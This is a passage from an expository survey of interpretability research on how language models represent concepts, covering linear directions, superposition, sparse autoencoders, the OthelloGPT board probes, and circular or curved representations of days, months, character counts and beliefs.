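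Another solution is to change the symbols. In 2025, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell published tests of letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. People still did well, but the GPT models they tested, GPT-4 and its predecessors, did much worse than with the normal alphabet. This is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug published a result the same year that is less tied to particular products. They found that ordinary networks generalize to new combinations of familiar components when they have enough data and the training examples cover enough of the possible combinations. When the networks succeeded, a linear probe could also recover the components from their activations, which connects the networks' behaviour to their internal structure.

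### Learned systematicity

Evidence from inside the networks answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of what makes a network systematic, which success on a test does not. A network that uses one vector for "clever" in several roles has a mechanism that links its representation of the clever doctor to its representation of the clever lawyer. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have recognised this kind of answer, since the mechanism depends on parts and roles.

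It leaves open why the network acquired such a mechanism. Zhao and Du (2026) propose an explanation in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, based on small transformers trained on simple programs. Early in training, attention goes mostly to common symbols such as "=" and ";". The signal that trains a head to attend to the right variable is roughly proportional to the attention that variable already gets, so it is about a hundred times weaker when the variable gets 0.1 per cent of the attention than when it gets 10 per cent. Once the network has mastered the common symbols, attention shifts and, on their account, the head quickly learns a general link between where a program uses a variable and where it defines it. This explains why binding appears late and suddenly, but their derivation assumes that training rewards a general link.

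The task determines whether a network is rewarded for building structured representations. McCoy and colleagues' sorting networks had the same designs as their reversing networks but largely did without roles, because sorting doesn't need them. Lake and Baroni's transformer became systematic because its training penalized unsystematic answers to its puzzles. As Fodor and Pylyshyn said, the architecture alone doesn't guarantee systematicity, so the explanation has to include what the network learned from. Language models learn from text written by people who already think systematically, so they may partly inherit their systematicity from those people.

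This kind of explanation is harder to extend to children. They also learn from systematic speakers, but they hear far less language than a model reads, and Pinker's evidence suggests that they treat subjects and objects as the same kind of phrase from the start. Either children learn this pattern from much less evidence than networks need, or they begin with a preference for it. If a network became systematic from only as much speech as a child hears, without a built-in preference, that would be strong evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that the mind's architecture must supply systematicity.

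## Concepts as directions inside language models

The equation that McCoy and colleagues fitted to language models describes an activation as a sum of vectors, one for each word in its role. Many researchers assume that models represent all kinds of features this way, as directions that add up. A feature can be any property of the input that researchers try to find or change, such as whether a text is in French, reviews a film favourably or is about a bridge. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, a phrase that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, made popular. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from 2025.

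The strong form of the hypothesis is that networks represent every feature they use as a direction, and the weak form is that they represent some features this way. A single clear exception would refute the strong form. Researchers have already reported several, such as the circle on which some models place the days of the week, but most work in the field needs only the weak form.

### Reading a concept and changing it

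*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three things researchers mean when they call a concept linear. In the subspace version, the vectors between paired words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen", all point in the same direction. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept from an activation. In the intervention version, adding a vector to the activation changes that concept and no other.

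Their theory connects the three at the last step, where the model chooses the next word. The model has a vector *c* for the context and a vector *w* for each word it could produce, and a word's probability is proportional to e^(*c·w*). Suppose four words have the vectors below. The last two columns show how much each word's score *c·w* changes when we add a vector to *c*.

| Word | Vector | Adding (1, 0) | Adding (1, −1) |
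|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| roi (French for "king") | (1, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| reine (French for "queen") | (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |

The step from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1, 1). If we know that the next word is "king" or "queen", the log odds of "queen" are *c* · (1, 0), so the gender step also works as a probe. A probe trained on ordinary text might do worse. If French texts were mostly about men, it could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness.

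However, the gender step, (1, 0), is a poor steering vector, because adding it to the context makes French words more likely as well as female ones. To change gender alone, we have to add a vector at right angles to the language step, such as (1, −1). So the vector for changing a concept differs from the one for reading it.

Park and colleagues relate the two vectors by replacing the ordinary dot product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are separable because all four combinations exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product is any product of two vectors that is zero for every pair of separable concepts. The one they use is

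⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(*w*)⁻¹ *v*

where Cov(*w*) is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the word vectors vary together across the vocabulary. For the four words above, its inverse has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the gender step (1, 0) by this matrix gives (4, −4), which points the same way as the steering vector (1, −1). Multiplying the language step (1, 1) gives (0, 4), which changes the language but not the gender. The causal inner product therefore turns each reading vector into the matching steering vector, and it puts gender and language at right angles, since (4, −4) · (1, 1) = 0.

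We have no special reason to use the ordinary dot product to measure angles between word vectors. If we double the first number in every word vector and halve it in every context vector, all the probabilities stay the same, but the angles between words change. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it can't determine which set of angles is right. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same freedom to put words and contexts into one shared space.

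The formula depends on the assumption that learning one concept's value for a random vocabulary word reveals almost nothing about a separable concept. Even under that assumption, it is one of a family of causal inner products, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among them. In the language model LLaMA-2, they found consistent steps for gender, translation, plurals and capitals, but not for parts and wholes.

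Many concepts also lack an opposite that could supply the pairs. For "animal", no particular word differs from "dog" only in not naming an animal. A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives each such concept its own vector. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird and fish, is then a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each value. Park and others tested this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning.

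### More features than dimensions

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a model with 4,000 dimensions could represent only 4,000 features. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

They demonstrated it with a small network that compresses a list of feature values *x* into a shorter vector and then tries to restore the list:

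*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two features share a single dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If the first has the value 0.8 and the second is absent, *h* is 0.8 and the network restores both values correctly. If the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.6, *h* is 0.2, so the network outputs 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second.

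Whether it is worthwhile for features to share dimensions depends on how often they occur together. If two features are each present 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both are present in only 1 per cent of cases. In one of Elhage and colleagues' examples, when features were usually present, the network gave its two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that common and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones can share dimensions with less interference.

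Superposition would explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. It also makes the hypothesis that concepts are directions harder to test, because researchers can't find the features by examining neurons one at a time, and pushing an activation along one feature's direction may change other features too.

### How many features a layer can hold

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate the limits of superposition. They distinguish linear representation, in which an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe can recover each feature with small error. If the model has *m* features and at most *k* are active at once, about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough for both, and they prove that nearly as many are necessary. If non-linear probes are allowed,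 about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough.

For a million features with 100 active at once, the formulas give about 138,000 and 920 dimensions. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so these numbers are useful only for comparison. The total number of features has little effect, because squaring it only doubles log *m*. Doubling *k*, the number active at once, quadruples the dimensions that linear reading requires.

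The square comes from interference between features. A probe for one feature picks up a little of every other active feature. In the worst case, all *k* of these errors have the same sign, so each must be smaller than 1/*k* of the total error allowed. Random vectors in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d*, and making that *k* times smaller takes *k*² times as many dimensions. But errors with mixed signs partly cancel. With 100 active features in 4,000 dimensions, they typically add up to about √(100/4000) = 0.16, whereas 100 errors of typical size with the same sign would add up to about 1.6. If occasional mistakes are acceptable, a model therefore needs far fewer dimensions than the guarantee requires.

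Garg and colleagues also show that feature vectors don't have to be nearly orthogonal. Suppose a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Each probe only has to be at right angles to the other feature's vector, as with the unbinding vectors for overlapping roles. A feature's probe can therefore point in quite a different direction from the vector the model adds to represent that feature.

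### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train, without labels, on a language model's activations. It learns its own list of features, whereas a probe finds a feature that the researcher already has in mind.

1. The encoder gives every feature on the list a score, by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's encoder weights and adding a bias. It sets negative scores to zero.
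2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds the results, to rebuild the activation.

Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the sum of the scores. The penalty pushes most scores to zero.

The best-known feature found this way is for the Golden Gate Bridge. Adly Templeton and colleagues reported finding it in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. In an example with invented numbers, a passage about the bridge produces the activation (1.8, 2.4), and the autoencoder has three features.

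| Feature | Encoder weights | Bias | Score | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | (3, 4) | −12 | 3 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| cooking | (1, −1) | 0 | −0.6, set to 0 | (1, 0) |
| computer code | (−2, 1) | 0 | −1.2, set to 0 | (0, 1) |

The bridge feature alone rebuilds the activation, since 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). A mixture of 1.8 cooking and 2.4 code would rebuild it just as well, but those scores add up to 4.2 instead of 3, so training favours the bridge feature. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts on which it scores highest.

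Researchers can also test a feature by raising its score. Raising the bridge feature's score from 3 to 10 adds 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) to the activation. According to Lee and colleagues, raising the real feature's score made Claude write about the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers on the same project reported features for security flaws in code, flattery and deception.

An autoencoder returns a list of directions no matter what it is trained on, so the list by itself is not evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The bridge feature is better evidence because changing it had the expected effect. The method also assumes that features are sparse. Without the sparsity penalty, nothing in the example would favour one bridge feature over a mixture of cooking and code.

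### The Othello board

The clearest test of the hypothesis comes from a network trained on a single task. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and capture each other's discs by surrounding them. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. Non-linear probes could still recover the state of the board from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly.

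In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tried again, labelling discs "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white.

| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
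| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game is right 61.8 per cent of the time. About half the board is empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right roughly three-quarters of the time. The linear probe for black and white did little better than that.

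We can see why by writing "mine" as +1 and "yours" as −1, and black's turn as +1 and white's as −1. A disc is black when the two numbers multiply to +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them, and no weighted sum separates the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). So whether a feature is linear depends on how we define it, even though "mine or yours" and "black or white" carry the same information once we know whose turn it is.

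Nanda and colleagues then checked that the network uses these directions. They added the vector for "mine" to the activations for a square that held the opponent's disc, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors, down from 2.72 without the added vector. Making a square look empty reduced the average to 0.02. Li's team had needed repeated adjustments with a non-linear probe to get a similar result (0.12 errors) when changing a disc's colour.

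OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board only partly explains how it plays. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also uses simpler rules when few squares are left, but changing its board representation still changed its moves late in the game. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), also found that probes could classify squares as "mine" or "yours" with high accuracy, and a linear probe worked even on a single-layer version of the network.

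### Linear maps for relations

For relations in language models, researchers have tested something broader than a fixed direction. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Evan Hernandez and colleagues took the middle-layer vector *s* for a subject, such as "Miles Davis", and the final vector *o* from which the model predicts the answer, "trumpet". They then tested whether a single matrix *W* and vector *b* could replace the computation in between for everyone in the relation "plays the instrument":

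*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

To find *W*, they calculated how small changes in *s* would change *o* and averaged the results over several examples. Adding a fixed step, as in a word analogy, is the special case in which *W* leaves every vector unchanged. That version did badly here, and so did using *s* in place of *o*. A matrix can also send two different vectors to the same answer, which a fixed step can't. For example, if Chicago is at (3, 9) and Springfield at (3, 1), and the first number identifies the state, a matrix that deletes the second number gives the same answer for both cities.

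The method worked well for some relations and hardly at all for others. It matched the model's answer for more than 80 per cent of countries when predicting their largest cities, but for fewer than 30 per cent of stars when predicting their constellations. The model, GPT-J, correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched more than 6 per cent of its answers for this relation. GPT-J apparently retrieved these facts non-linearly.

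Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that frequency in the training text predicts much of this difference. They counted how often 10,488 subjects and answers occurred together in the text that three models learned from. They also measured how often an edit based on the linear map changed the model's answer to another subject's, such as from "trumpet" to "guitar". The edits' success correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers occurred together, and at 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects alone.

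The edits worked more than 90 per cent of the time once the pairs in a relation had occurred together in the training text an average of about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good linear maps then, so frequency seems to matter more than how long the model has trained. Merullo and colleagues could also use the quality of the linear maps to estimate roughly how often a term occurred in the training text of a model their method had not been fitted to.

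These are correlations, and relations also differ in ways other than frequency. Chief executives change every few years, for example, while a country's largest city rarely does. Training two models on texts that differ only in how often certain pairs occur would show whether frequency is the cause.

### Hierarchies of concepts

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, applied such maps to chains of categories, such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They fitted a separate map for each level and subject area, and tested it on branches left out of the fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They used only facts the models already got right.

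Accuracy is how often the method picked the right parent category from an activation. To measure causal effect, the researchers edited the activation. For example, they subtracted the vector for "part of France" from the activation for "Paris" and added the vector for "part of Germany". They then counted how often the model gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table shows results for the smallest and largest of the four models.

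| Subject area | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 3B | Causal effect, Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy, Qwen3 14B | Causal effect, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| places | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |
| people | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| organisations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |

For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the method could usually read the category but could rarely change it. Likewise, when the researchers used a map from one subject area in another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but the edits mostly stopped working. The model therefore does not always rely on a direction that a probe can read. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the larger model may use a non-linear representation for its predictions. It may also just be harder to edit.

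The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the 3,000 to 5,000 in each model, and different subject areas used different dimensions. So "is a kind of" does not seem to have a single direction shared by athletes, mammals and cities. But the arrangement of categories was similar across areas. On a measure that compares the shapes of two sets of points without pairing individual points, the average distance between two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text.

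### Directions that overlap as human judgments do

Researchers who steer models often assume they can adjust each feature without changing the others. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested this assumption in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They built 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as soft and hard or beautiful and ugly, and placed 360 words along each. For every pair, the words' positions correlated with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans, with coefficients ranging from a little over 0.3 to over 0.8.

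The directions also overlapped in ways that matched human ratings. If people tended to rate beautiful things as soft, for example, the directions for beauty and softness had a high cosine similarity in the model. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation among the 32 directions in a small Llama model and more than 33 per cent in a large one. They would have accounted for only 9 per cent if the directions had been at right angles and equal in length.

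When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's vector towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call the thing soft. Such side effects were larger between directions with higher cosines. This strongly supports the geometric claim, because an angle inside the model predicted both human judgments and the result of an intervention. The example of "king" and "roi" suggests that steering with a vector at right angles to the other concepts' reading vectors might avoid the side effects. If they remained, that would mean the model links beauty and softness in some way these vectors don't capture.

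Steering had weaker effects in the large model, even on the intended scale, so resistance to edits is a plausible explanation for the low causal scores of Qwen3 14B too.

### What could refute the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is almost impossible to refute. If a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that the weak form only claims some features are. A defender can also redefine the feature after the fact, as in the Othello study. The new definition in that study was convincing because it predicted what would happen when the researchers changed the board. A redefinition that only improved a probe's accuracy would be much less convincing.

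Success with one feature or model is also weak evidence about others. Park and colleagues studied gender through words such as "king" and "queen", while Templeton and colleagues studied gender bias in sentences about nurses, and the two "gender" features may not have the same geometry. Researchers also have to gather the evidence again as new models replace old ones.

Theory and experiment also concern different parts of the model. The proofs by Park and colleagues, and similar work by Yibo Jiang and colleagues, apply only to the last layer, where the model multiplies a context vector by word vectors. They therefore do not justify using linear methods in the middle layers, where the best experimental evidence comes from. In a 28-layer model, probes and steering for features such as refusal and truthfulness worked best at the 15th layer, and several of the known non-linear representations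 are in the last layer. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

The evidence from right angles is weaker than it looks, because two random directions in a model with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles and polytopes Park's team found appear practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. For example, any three points not on a line form a triangle, whether or not they stand for mammal, bird and fish. Multiplying by the inverse covariance adds to the problem, since it evens out the spread of the word vectors and can make unrelated directions nearly orthogonal.

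This objection does not weaken the evidence from the interventions. Random vectors would also be nearly at right angles to each other, but adding one would not reliably turn "king" into "queen". The objection also doesn't explain the overlaps that Kozlowski and Boutyline found, because random directions would hardly overlap at all.

### Stating a claim precisely

Two proposals from September 2026 are meant to make claims about linear representation easier to test. Lee and colleagues would require every claim to name a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of test data. A feature would then count as linearly *represented* if some linear probe reads it from those data with an error below a stated limit. The model would count as *using* the representation if a stated intervention changes the output as it should.

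If a feature counts as linearly represented when a linear probe's error is at most 5 per cent, then the middle layers of OthelloGPT linearly represent "mine, yours or empty" for ordinary games, with an error of about 1 per cent, but not "black, white or empty", with an error of about 25 per cent. Both claims are testable, but each covers very little. A general theory would need rules that predict which features will be linear in which models. The frequency thresholds of Merullo and colleagues are an early example.

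Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about linear representation should state which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same. These changes form a group, meaning that they can be combined and undone. A larger group leaves fewer properties unchanged, so there are fewer properties that a claim can be about.

| Changes that count as redescription | Properties that survive |
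|---|---|
| any reversible linear change, and shifts | lines and planes, and what a linear probe can read |
| rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts | the above, and angles between directions |
| rotations, reflections and shifts | the above, and lengths and distances |

The choice affects whether a probe and a steering vector can count as the same direction. Suppose both are (1, 1), and we double the first number of every activation. The steering vector becomes (2, 1), because it is a step between activations. The probe has to become (0.5, 1) to keep giving the same readings. Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.8, although the model behaves the same way. A researcher who says a probe has found the steering direction therefore assumes this rescaling is not allowed.

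Yao and colleagues find similar shifts within single studies. Andy Arditi and colleagues identified a vector for refusing requests. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and they also removed the part of each activation that lies along it, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, but they support slightly different claims about what the "refusal direction" is.

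Attention compares queries with keys by their dot products, so doubling every query and halving every key leaves the model's output unchanged. More general paired changes to queries and keys also cancel out, including some that alter the angles between keys. Those angles therefore depend on how the model is written down, not on what it computes. These changes don't affect the vectors that pass from layer to layer, so the argument doesn't apply to them. A reversible linear change of coordinates would preserve the accuracy of the Othello probes but could alter the cosines that Kozlowski and Boutyline measured. Still, those cosines successfully predicted side effects, which is a reason to take the model's own coordinates seriously.

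A reversible linear change preserves planes as well as lines, so on this account a linear feature can have more than one dimension. Models that place the days of the week on a circle, which lies in a plane, would then contradict the claim that every feature is a single direction but still fit the claim that features occupy flat subspaces.

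## Concepts that form circles and curved surfaces

If a model placed the days of the week along a single direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, Sunday would be the day furthest from Monday, even though Monday comes right after it. Reordering the days doesn't help, because the week is a cycle with no ends, unlike a line.

Two numbers are enough. If we count the days from Monday as 0 to Sunday as 6, we can put day *k* at

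(cos(360° × *k*/7), sin(360° × *k*/7))

These seven points lie on a circle, 51.4 degrees apart. With a radius of 1, every day is 0.87 from both its neighbours and 1.95 from the two days opposite it. Moving forward in time is now a rotation, so counting past Sunday needs no special rule. For example, Saturday is day 5, at 257.1 degrees, and moving three days forward adds 154.3 degrees. The sum is 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of Tuesday.

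A circle is a simple example of a manifold, a smooth curve or surface within a larger space.

### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes by grouping sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. Among 1,000 groups from the small model GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in the larger Mistral 7B.

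A circle has two coordinates, which could simply be two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues therefore count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude can vary independently, so a place on a map might be two features. On a circle, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, however we turn the axes. Real activations meet this definition only approximately, so the researchers score how closely each feature meets it.

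Questions such as "Two days from Monday is" tested whether models use the circles. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 questions about months and 29 of 49 about weekdays, while Mistral 7B correctly answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it did no better than guessing.

In the two larger models, the researchers then moved the activation for the day or month to another position on its circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The two coordinates of the position on the circle therefore carried nearly all the information the model used about the starting day or month.

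This is strong evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not against the broader claim that features occupy flat subspaces. It is also consistent with the claim that concepts are geometric, because the circle represents the order of the days by distances and angles.

### Rotating or adding

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to calculate with months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic use rotation instead.

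They tested this by copying part of an activation from one question into another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, made the model give the expected number (or that number plus 100) in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers when copied. If the model had only rotated a circle of months, 3 and 15 would have been the same point and produced the same number.

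The model's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't use a rotation. Most came from questions that run past the end of the cycle, such as which month is two months after December, and a rotation would handle those like any other question.

The model still uses circles, representing the sum by its position on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 is at the same point as 4. Researchers could find these circles with probes trained on ordinary sums. Changing the positions on them changed the model's answers about months and weekdays, although the researchers had to amplify the change tenfold. The result is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the day used in the calculation but did not show how the calculation worked.

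### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a model computing with a curve. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model's input does not mark the margin, and it consists of tokens of varying length instead of single characters. If a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42, adding "tin" and a space makes 46, which fits, but adding "aluminum" and a space makes 51, so the model has to break the line.

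The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay in order along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe could still predict the count, explaining 98.5 per cent of its variation. An accurate linear probe therefore does not prove that a model stores a quantity along a straight line.

The model stores the line width on a similar curve and uses attention to compare the two by their dot product. If the count and the width were single numbers, this would be ordinary multiplication, and 45 characters on a 50-character line would give the same result as 30 on a 75-character line (2,250). On a circle, the result can depend on the difference instead. If each character corresponds to 2 degrees, count *i* is at 2*i* degrees and width *k* at 2*k* degrees. An attention head that first rotates the count by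 10 degrees then calculates

cos(2*i* + 10° − 2*k*)

This peaks at 1 when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. For example, it is 1 for 45 characters out of 50 and 0.17 for 30 out of 75.

Haiku's attention heads do something similar with their more complicated curves. The vectors for a count and a width have a cosine of at most about 0.25 before the rotation, which brings the cosine for a count and a slightly larger width close to 1. A single head can give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model adds the outputs of several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the margin. In later layers, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

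Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions that represent the count had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activity in those dimensions with its average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

### Why the curve bends

A model could give each count from 1 to 150 its own perpendicular direction, but this would take 150 dimensions. Placing the counts along a straight line needs only one dimension, but the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, which removes most differences in length.

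A circle keeps the lengths equal but crowds the points. If 150 points share a circle of radius 1, neighbours are only 0.04 apart. Bending the curve into further dimensions makes it longer and gives the points more room. For example, we can add a second circle that the points go round five times, and shrink both so that every vector still has length 1:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2

Neighbours are now 0.15 apart, so noise is less likely to confuse them, but some distant counts become similar again. Counts 15 apart have a cosine of −0.10, while counts 30 apart have a cosine of 0.65. Gurnee and colleagues found ripples of this kind in Haiku's vectors. They also showed, in a simplified model, that the best possible arrangement has ripples when many values share a few dimensions.

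### Steering along the curve

Adding a steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, which can take it off the curve. On a circle of weekdays with radius 1, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, far from the points for any of the days.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering Llama 3.1 8B along a curve with steering it along a straight line. To find the curve, they averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28, close to the output, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they steered along the curve, the model's probabilities shifted from one day of the week to the next in order. When they steered along the straight line, the probabilities jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became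 more likely than any day.

The table shows how far the probabilities strayed, over the whole path, from those the model produces without steering. Lower is better.

| Concept | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve did better by a factor of 2.8 on average. The method partly explains this, because a curve fitted through the activations for Tuesday and Wednesday should produce those answers along the way. In a more informative second experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a smooth sequence of output probabilities and had a program search for activations that would produce it. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the fitted curve, the resulting paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. The match was weaker for ages (0.47 against 0.24).

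Both routes end at the same point, so the choice matters mainly to someone who wants the values in between.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

The points between weekdays on the circle may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves Monday's position slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

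When they steered Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at layer 2, its output barely changed near each day's position and switched quickly between days. The output changed smoothly only when they steered at a late layer, such as the one Wurgaft and colleagues had used.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that the points between the days could represent. Clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the time that the model predicted for a train by at most about a minute, while moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the time by one to two hours. Uncertainty about the day didn't produce points between the days either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the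 activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre. In text from the web, the preceding words shifted all seven days together without rotating the circle.

These results fit the older idea that concepts are regions. If every point in a plane belongs to the nearest of seven prototypes on a circle, one for each day, the plane divides into seven wedges that meet at the centre. Gupta and colleagues found that small changes to an activation had the least effect along seven spokes running outwards from the days, as one would expect along the middle of each wedge. On this reading, the model represents the day whose wedge contains the activation, and neighbouring days have wedges next to each other around the circle.

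Weekdays are an easy case for this view because they are already separate. Part of the pattern also came from the model's scores for the day names, although a weaker version remained when those words were excluded. The researchers left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

### Beliefs and stars

Numerical estimates vary continuously. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 a long list of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution's mean and spread. Varying the mean from 300 to 700 moved the activations along a curve, and varying the spread moved them along another curve at right angles to the first.

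They call these curves belief manifolds, because each point corresponds to what the model predicts next. A probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 worked on nearby means but not on distant ones, so no single direction represented the mean across the whole range. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 also made the predictions spread out much too widely by the time the predicted mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to its original value. Here the points between the ends are meaningful, because other lists of numbers produce activations there.

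Some concepts may need a surface instead of a curve. For objects in the sky, Storan and colleagues' theory predicts a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for this sphere in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They inserted the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". For each object, they fitted a linear regression to all the others and used it to predict the object's position from the model's activations.

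This worked well in the best layers of all but one model, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guessing. For scale, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. The researchers also ruled out a flat map, which has to cut the sky somewhere and put neighbouring stars at opposite edges.

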